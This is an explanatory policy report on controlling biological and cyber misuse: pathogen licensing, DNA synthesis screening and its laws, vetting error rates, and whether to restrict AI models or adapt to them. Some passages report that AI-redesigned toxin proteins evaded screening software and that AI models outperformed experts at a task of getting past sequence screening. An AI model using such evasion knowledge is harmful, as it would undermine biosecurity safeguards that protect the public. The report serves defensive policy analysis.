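The older approach is to license the people who hold pathogens. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory worker with links to white supremacists, used the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory to obtain plague bacteria by post from an American culture collection. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because having the bacteria was not a crime. Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996 and, after the anthrax letters, extended them to possession.

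The resulting Federal Select Agent Program covers several dozen pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it together. A laboratory that wants to hold a select agent must register, accept inspections and report any theft or loss. The FBI vets each person who will have access, and the law excludes several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have also had to assess whether staff are suitable and keep monitoring them for warning signs, partly because Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax case, had worked with anthrax lawfully for years.

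Britain has a similar regime. Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 regulates universities and other sites that store or work with certain pathogens and toxins, according to the UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*.

These rules work best when the only way to get a pathogen is from someone who already has it, and DNA synthesis provides another way. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct, from DNA they had ordered from a company. Anyone who secretly made a select agent this way would be breaking the law, but inspectors visit registered laboratories and would have no reason to visit theirs. The programme covers some genetic material as well as living organisms, but it leaves out most pieces of a dangerous pathogen's DNA, many of which have ordinary uses in research.

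### What happens to an order

Suppose a university virologist orders DNA from a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. The provider, the company that makes the DNA, starts with sequence screening. Its own software or an outside firm's compares the order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. The software flags any order that seems to contain a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA that could help someone make a dangerous biological agent. A biologist may then review the match, because harmless organisms often share DNA with dangerous ones.

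The provider also screens the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent policies, including British guidance, an international standard and an industry protocol, and finds that they largely agree. Providers should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, they should also check that the customer is a legitimate user of such material and that the order has a legitimate purpose. The virologist's order will therefore get all three checks, while a colleague's order for yeast DNA will get only the first.

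The provider's staff then ask follow-up questions, and might want to see her published research or confirmation from her university's biosafety officer, who oversees laboratory safety there. They cannot turn away everyone who orders a sequence of concern. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* points out that legitimate research often needs DNA from dangerous pathogens.

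If the answers are unconvincing, the provider can refuse the order and report it. Under a US policy issued in November 2026, the screening firm will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier will report any concern it cannot resolve. Suppliers will have to keep their records for at least eight years, far longer than European sellers of explosive precursors must. Keeping records for a long time matters more in biology because someone may need years to turn an order into a weapon.

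Sequence screening is better developed than customer screening. Edward You represented the FBI when the government wrote its first guidance for DNA providers, and he describes that work in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). The group had to work out what people were ordering and what they intended to do with it. He recalls that it had more expertise on the first question and did much less on the second. He would now invite people who understand logistics and relationships between customers and vendors.

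Customer screening also has the same weaknesses as other credential checks. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, notes that a malicious customer may work at a legitimate institution or pose as a qualified researcher, and that watch lists differ between countries. AI can help an impostor describe a convincing research project, but it helps less if the company finds the biosafety officer's contact details itself and the officer has never heard of the customer.

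### How well screening has done in tests

In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the screening system with the FBI's approval. They ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 providers, and 36 filled the order.

The test was demanding because the researchers had tried to make their orders hard to detect. The pieces were harmless by themselves and legal to sell. Some companies may have recognised the DNA but judged the customer to be legitimate, so the result does not measure the software alone. It is still a poor result for the system as a whole, because an attacker only needs the DNA to arrive. Assembling the pieces would have been much harder for most people, as it was for the novices in Active Site's trial.

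AI creates a different problem for sequence screening. The software has relied heavily on similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI tools can design proteins that may do the same job as a known toxin but have quite different sequences. In a computer-based study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and checked whether four screening programs would recognise the new versions. The programs' results varied widely, and some missed a large share.

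The researchers had warned the software's developers before publishing, and most of them updated their programs. Afterwards the programs caught an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. The remaining 3% is small, but an attacker with an AI tool could produce thousands of designs. Nobody made the proteins, however, so it is unclear how many would have been dangerous. An attacker would have to test them to find out, which takes laboratory skill. The team also restricted access to its most sensitive data. Other researchers have to apply to an independent biosecurity organisation, which checks who they are and why they want it.

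Newer AI models can find weaknesses with less help from experts. ABC-Bench, the test in which models programmed a laboratory robot, also included a task on getting past sequence screening. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, every AI system tested did better than the median expert. Screening software will therefore need regular updates and repeated testing, like software that detects computer viruses.

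Several organisations are preparing to do that testing. The engineering biology consortium EBRC (2025) told the US government that independent assessors should begin with sequence screening, because existing definitions of a sequence of concern are good enough to measure a provider's basic performance. NIST, the federal standards agency, has developed test data for this purpose. EBRC also wanted the government to support measurable standards for the other parts of screening. Until those exist, a company could get an excellent score for its software even if its staff rarely question what customers tell them.

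In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out the foundation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Even if the second target is met, one provider in ten would fail, so they also want policies and public statements to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which providers would let an order through. This is hard to combine with openness, because honest buyers and legislators need to know which companies screen well, but publishing the results would also inform attackers.

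### What the law requires

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* traces it to industry groups that began studying the risk about 20 years ago, partly so that any government requirements would be sensible. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. The leading companies later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders and customers. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and did not replace it until 2023, when the federal health department added recommendations for customers and for makers of synthesis machines (HHS, 2023).

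In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. Starting in April 2025, researchers with federal grants would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that followed its screening framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they finished 15 months after that deadline.

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. People and organisations with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved companies called "Adherent Suppliers". The 2024 framework relied mainly on companies' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, NIST will verify the screening firms, and the health and agriculture departments will keep a public list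 of approved suppliers (CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that violating the policy can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise what their staff buy.

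The policy depends on federal money, so its main gap is that it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who buy with their own funds. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. President Trump's 2025 order had aimed to extend screening to such research, but the policy only encourages this. An attacker working alone would be unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy protects against him only if suppliers choose to screen everyone. Many may do so because running separate systems for federally funded and other customers is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen.

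Some US legal duties already apply regardless of who pays for an order. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* notes that providers may not supply certain regulated or export-controlled sequences to people who are not authorised to have them. Providers therefore have to screen for at least those sequences to avoid breaking the law, even though no law requires them to follow the government's screening guidance.

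Two bills in Congress would go further. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), in February 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. These companies would have to screen for listed sequences and verify customers' identity and legitimacy. Inspectors would audit them and place test orders at random intervals. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in penalties, and an individual up to $500,000.

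The bill would also set up a way to compare suspicious orders across companies, which matters because a DNA provider, like a chemical seller, sees only its own customers' requests. An expedited procedure for provisional listings would add new threats to the bill's list faster than the EU adds drug precursors to its own.

S. 3741 applies only to sales to people in the United States, so an American company could still sell to an unscreened buyer abroad. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to cover foreign customers too. It proposes merging S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

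The European Commission proposed an EU Biotech Act in December 2025, citing as a reason that national screening rules differ or do not exist. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal would impose screening and reporting duties for high-risk products and synthesis machines. A new advisory group would monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models used in biology. The United Kingdom has detailed but voluntary guidance for providers and users.

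| Measure | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US select agent and export rules | Anyone who holds or supplies listed material | Mandatory |
| US policy of November 2026 | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Issued, in full force from October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Companies that sell DNA or synthesis machines to people in the US | Bill before Congress |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers of high-risk products and synthesis machines | Proposal |
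| UK Act of 2001, Part 7 | Sites that hold certain pathogens and toxins | Mandatory |
| UK screening guidance | DNA providers and users | Voluntary |

Screening covers only one route to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy, cites her view that screening is necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

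### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Scientists like it because they don't have to wait for a delivery. Its disadvantage for screening is that no outside company sees each sequence unless the machine sends it to one.

The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes the 2023 American guidance, which recommended that benchtop synthesiser manufacturers limit use to authorised people, keep records of what each machine makes and protect the machine against tampering. The November 2026 policy is stricter and requires any machine bought under it to refuse jobs that a verified screening firm hasn't authorised, although the machine may work offline to a limited extent under conditions NIST has verified. A manufacturer that removed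 this restriction would lose its federally funded customers, whereas DJI was free to remove its drones' no-fly limits.

Second-hand machines are a larger problem. The policy applies only to new equipment, and laboratories already own many older synthesisers. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require them to. A laboratory that closes or upgrades may sell its machine to a dealer who knows nothing about the eventual user. S. 3741 mentions resellers of synthesis equipment, but its definition of a seller is awkwardly worded and may not cover a university disposing of one old machine.

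The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests two ways for manufacturers to keep some control over DNA synthesisers after the first sale. They should track machines that pass to new users, and they should restrict sales of the special chemicals the machines need to legitimate customers, including people who acquired a machine from someone else. The second idea seems more practical because owners have to keep buying chemicals to use their machines, so someone who got one through an unrecorded sale would face a check at the next purchase. This works only if the supplies are proprietary, because otherwise an owner refused by the manufacturer could buy compatible chemicals from another firm.

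### Laboratories that work for outside customers

A customer can also pay a contract laboratory to do experiments. Some of these laboratories are highly automated and take orders online. At a laboratory like AutoDNA in Shanghai, the customer never has to handle the DNA, so checking only where the DNA was delivered will identify a respectable laboratory.

The DNA provider in such a case has screened the contract laboratory, a real business with trained staff, but may not know who wanted the DNA. Recent customer screening standards include checks along the supply chain for this reason. The American policy also lets providers, manufacturers and third-party vendors meet its requirements jointly, so one company could be responsible for checking the final customer. Each company could assume that another has done the check unless they agree in writing who will.

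Even a perfect check on DNA would not cover everything a contract laboratory does. The laboratory might receive a sample from the customer, or perform a worrying experiment with materials that are harmless by themselves. The November policy and S. 3741 focus on sales of DNA and machines, and neither seems to require laboratories to screen experiments. To do so, a laboratory would have to ask what a project is meant to achieve, and its staff are better qualified to judge the answer than a DNA salesman. Its records would also show the full series of a customer's requests.

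Automation could weaken this protection. A scientist who carries out an experiment by hand has several days to question why it was requested. If software receives the request, plans the work and runs the robots, the laboratory has to add a step where a person or a separate program reviews the request. Adding this step is easiest while automated laboratories still need staff.

### Cost and confidentiality

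Companies that screen orders carefully compete with companies that don't. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* explains that companies bear the costs of screening, while all of society benefits from the added security. Even firms that believe in screening may therefore invest too little in it. The usual remedy is to hold every company to the same screening requirement, and several major American manufacturers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market.

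An open letter in June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of American DNA companies. The AI companies have less to lose, since the new duties would fall on another industry and might relieve some of the pressure to restrict their own models. Support from the DNA manufacturers, who would have to do the work, is better evidence that the burden is manageable. But large firms can spread the cost of software and trained staff over many orders, which may be harder for small competitors.

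Screening a typical order seems to cost little. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a figure of £0.95 per order for checking legitimacy when customers buy gene-length DNA, though it also describes cost as a major barrier to wider screening. This average can mislead, because most orders need little attention while a flagged one may take an expert hours. Public bodies and universities will also have to pay. The November policy makes NIST's work depend on available funding, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, doubts that the money is assured. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects much more work for biosafety officers.

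Screening can also threaten confidentiality. A drug company's order may reveal a product it has not yet patented, so the company may object if its supplier sends the sequence to an outside firm or a government database. Some systems use encryption to compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the order to the screening firm or the list to the customer. S. 3741 calls for methods that protect privacy when companies share information about orders, and it exempts customers' details from public records requests.

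Providers may also hesitate to warn one another about a suspicious customer, who might be innocent and could sue. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that share such information. Without one, a customer refused by one provider can look new to the next. A safe harbour should also let people find out about and correct mistaken warnings, because a scientist whom every provider refuses could not continue working.

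Governments could avoid some of these problems by licensing customers directly, as some European countries do for private buyers of explosive precursors. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* considers this option but warns that requiring every customer to have a licence would severely restrict the market. Requiring one only for sequences of concern would affect far fewer people. The virologist could show the same licence to every provider instead of answering the same questions each time, and the authorities could revoke it if she became a risk. Someone would still have to decide which sequences require a licence, and providers would still have to screen every order to find them.

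S. 3741 contains a milder version of the same idea. Providers could offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimate work, and officials could exempt plainly harmless products from customer checks. Staff would then have more time for unusual orders, but an account at a trusted university would become more valuable to a thief or an insider. Providers could limit that risk by speeding up the check on the institution while still asking who will use a sequence of concern and why.

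## Error rates, costs and substitution across the controls

DNA providers, licensing boards and AI companies all have to pick out a few dangerous people from many honest ones. Even an accurate check does this badly when dangerous people are rare.

### The arithmetic of vetting

Suppose a million people apply for a permit and ten of them plan an attack. The vetting catches 80% of attackers and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else, so it stops eight attackers, lets two through and turns away about 10,000 honest people. Only about one in 1,250 of the people it refuses is dangerous, even though it is right about 99% of applicants.

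These controls flag many legitimate users mainly because attackers are rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a similar case, with ten spies among 10,000 government employees and a lie detector more accurate than any real one is likely to be. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, it also flags about 1,600 loyal employees. Police who test suspects have a much easier task because more of the people they test are guilty. By the council's calculations, someone who fails a less accurate test has an 81% chance of being guilty if half of the people tested are guilty, but only a 0.4% chance if one in 1,000 is.

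Agencies can spare honest people by making the polygraph test more lenient, but then they miss more spies. The US Defense Department reported in 2001 that 290 of the 8,784 people it had tested, about 3%, reacted significantly or gave useful information. The council concluded that most serious spies would pass a test that flags so few people. It also worried that officials would treat anyone who passed as cleared and relax their other precautions. Strict tests can harm employees' careers. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers involved were in effect suspended for years.

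A criminal records check is less arbitrary than a lie detector, but its catch rate is probably below 80%, since Anders Breivik and Richard Russell would both have passed one.

### How the design changes the result

The authorities can change whom they check, how many checks they use and what happens to people who fail. The same error rates then give quite different results:

| Design | Attackers stopped | Honest people refused |
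|---|---|---|
| Check all one million applicants | 8 | 10,000 |
| Check only the 20,000 who want the most dangerous materials | 8 | 200 |
| The same, but five attackers switch to an unrestricted material | 4 | 200 |
| Check all one million twice and refuse those who fail both checks | 6.4 | 100 |
| Check all one million twice and refuse those who fail either check | 9.6 | 19,900 |
| Report those who fail a single check instead of refusing them | Up to 8 | None, but 10,000 come under suspicion |

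Narrowing the permit works well if it covers what attackers need and few other people want. By contrast, checking a random half of the applicants would halve both the number of attackers stopped and the number of honest people refused. Each honest person checked would still face a 1% chance of refusal.

A second check helps only if it uses different evidence. The figures in the table apply only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two searches of the same criminal records would mostly repeat each other's errors, but a records search and a call to the applicant's employer might not.

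Reporting lets honest people buy what they need, but it moves the work to investigators. If each of the 10,000 reports takes two hours, checking them all would take about twelve full-time staff a year. If those staff recognise half of the eight attackers and get to their reports in time, they stop four. Norwegian customs sent Breivik's name to the security police, who did not investigate him before the attack. A short hold on suspicious purchases would give investigators a better chance of stopping an attacker, but it would cause honest buyers some delay.

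A wrong refusal also harms some people more than others. A gardener who cannot buy a strong fertiliser can usually use a weaker one, but a biologist who cannot order DNA may lose their career. It therefore makes sense to spend more on careful reviews and appeals for professionals than for hobbyists.

### Why rare attacks make controls hard to judge

If some kind of attack happens once every ten years on average and a new control halves that rate, the chance of a decade without an attack rises from 37% to 61%. So a decade without an attack is only weak evidence that the control works, and an attack is only weak evidence that it has failed, because even with the rate halved there is a 39% chance of at least one attack in a decade.

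The authorities also learn little from individual decisions. They rarely find out whether someone they refused was planning an attack, and they may never discover that someone they approved is a spy. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, but nobody knows how many it missed. The council thought polygraph tests probably deter some people, but was struck by how little research had tested this.

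Regulators can measure some parts of a control more easily than others. They can place test orders, as the MIT researchers did with influenza DNA, and count how many honest customers a provider refuses. Test orders show what happens when someone tries to get past a control, but not how many attackers it deters or how many go elsewhere.

### What makes a good control point

A control works best where there are few suppliers, few lawful users, no easy substitute and traceable purchases. Inspectors can visit a handful of suppliers regularly, and each supplier has a business to lose. If there are few lawful users, vetting turns away fewer honest people and an unusual buyer stands out. Investigators can use traceable purchases to connect orders from different sellers.

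Substitution can undo the gains from these controls, as it did with drug precursors and with fertiliser in Northern Ireland. The National Academies committee ranked explosive precursors partly by how useful they are to attackers. It asked whether each chemical suits both large and small bombs, whether bombers have used it before, and whether it depends on other specific chemicals. It also warned that the ranking could change at any time. These criteria help officials choose what to watch, but they do not measure the burden on lawful users, so a dangerous chemical can be a poor choice for controls if millions of people need it.

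The scores below are rough judgements of how well different kinds of control meet the four conditions. For controls on people, the supplier is the body that grants a licence or clearance.

| What is controlled | Few suppliers | Few lawful users | No easy substitute | Traceable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, including AI advice | Weak | Weak | Weak | Medium | Copies and open-weight models |
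| People, such as pilots and doctors | Strong | Medium | Medium | Strong | Insiders |
| Materials, such as drugs and precursors | Medium | Medium | Medium | Strong | Unlisted alternatives and theft |
| Devices, such as drones and DNA synthesisers | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Second-hand sales and tampering |
| Services, such as DNA synthesis | Medium | Strong | Medium | Strong | Providers that do not screen |

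Some rows combine very different cases. For example, fentanyl has far fewer lawful suppliers than fertiliser, and drones have far more lawful users than DNA synthesisers. Services score well because DNA providers can reserve their closest checks for the few customers who order sequences of concern. Knowledge scores worst, although an AI company can trace what people ask on its own service.

### Restricting AI or adapting to it

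People who worry about AI misuse disagree about how much to rely on restricting models. The case for restriction is strongest in biology, where one attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. A filter on a model can also block help with many kinds of attack, whereas a permit covers only certain materials.

Defences may also grow too slowly to replace restrictions. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that the physical infrastructure that protects people from disease cannot expand as fast as computing, but AI help for attackers might. A developer can release a new model in months, while a country may need years to build vaccine factories or improve the air in its buildings.

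In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could help people commit massively harmful attacks and that some will try, but she argues against trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading forever. She reasons that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, and an attacker needs only enough ability for the attack.

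In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) illustrate this fall in cost with OpenAI's GPT-3. The computing for the model cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls have avoided this problem because enriched uranium is still hard to make.

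Toner treats the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Once developers discover what their best models can do, governments and companies have a limited time to strengthen defences before attackers can use similar models. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner supports both measures but opposes permanent restriction.

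Supporters of restriction can reply that the buffer may be too short, as Toner admits. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. If defences are not ready by then, even a burdensome and imperfect restriction might save many lives.

Opponents reply that restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to keep working. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments would need to license model releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit ordinary access to capable models. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. They also call a policy built on one barrier brittle, since a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it.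 Spreading defences across society avoids that weakness, but it takes money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has been bad at this and that restricting a few companies is politically easier.

Falling costs seem to be a decisive argument against relying on restriction for many years, especially since the leading open-weight models are Chinese and American rules cannot recall them. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their governments could coordinate against this kind of misuse. Even if restriction fails, that does not guarantee that the other strategy will succeed.

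### Liability, detection and resilience

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it and remedy the damage. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, and limit how many people can open its most sensitive files. It can also keep misleading documents on its servers to reduce what the criminal gains if the attack succeeds. None of these measures depends on which model the criminal used.

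Legal liability is mostly useful for preventing harm, because suppliers who must pay for their carelessness have a reason to check customers and keep records even when no inspector is watching. It has little effect on an attacker who expects to die or has no money, so it works best on businesses that attackers have to deal with. It also suits a case against a seller who ignored an obvious warning better than one against an AI company whose model repeated public information, because victims would struggle to prove that the attack depended on the model. The damage from a large attack could also exceed what any company can pay. Compulsory insurance or a public compensation fund would help victims then, but a fund that charged careful and careless companies the same would weaken their reason to be careful.

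Detection can stop an attack in progress or limit its spread. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, has a chapter each on detection and attribution alongside prevention. Attribution, or working out who was responsible, can deter governments and groups that would fear retaliation. One basic gap in detection is that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

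Resilience limits the harm after the other controls have failed. Stocks of protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and vaccines that factories can produce quickly would help against an epidemic whether it came from an outsider, an insider or nature. Resilience matters most against insiders, whom access checks are least able to stop. It also turns no honest people away, though taxpayers must pay for it even if no attack comes.

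### Cybersecurity, where there is no material to license

Someone who wants to break into a computer system needs a computer and a way in, often a flaw in the system's software. They don't have to buy chemicals or DNA from a seller who could refuse. AI companies can limit who uses their strongest models, and payment services can make it harder for extortionists to collect money, but a saboteur doesn't need to be paid. Defenders therefore have to find and fix flaws before attackers use them.

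AI models have become much better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic test, they went from finding under 20% of flaws in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws that year by 13 November. Another count was slightly lower, at 97,664, but still about double the 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI.

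Fixes have not kept up with the discovery of software flaws. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, some without that review, and knew of 629 fixes, or about one for every eight reports. Users may not have installed all the fixes that were released.

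VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. Details appear in the ledger only after a waiting period, so the true number of fixes is probably closer to 629, but either number is small. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates, which suggests that other people, possibly including attackers, often find the same flaws.

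Cornelißen reports that attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found a similar rate among flaws discovered with AI, 14 out of 1,061. If that share holds, twice as many flaws would mean about twice as many exploited ones. Google, which uses a much narrower count, recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig (2026), in *Google*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total.

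Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to flaws that already had a fix. Attackers use AI to compare software before and after an update, work out what changed and target people who have not installed the update. Users therefore need to install each fix before attackers can exploit the flaw it reveals. Organisations can't install everything at once, so Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises them to start with exposed systems and flaws that attackers already exploit, instead of relying on severity scores.

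Cybersecurity is the best available test of the adaptation argument, and the results so far are mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automated tools have found flaws faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. However, schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack the staff to use them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and faster searches give them more reports to read. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service did not describe security flaws. They confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

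Early access to a restricted model therefore helps defenders only as far as they have people to check its findings, write fixes and install them. Money for maintainers and hospital technicians may now do more good than another search for flaws. Backups can help even when an attacker uses a flaw that nobody else had found, because a hospital that keeps recent copies of its records off the network can restore them after the attack.
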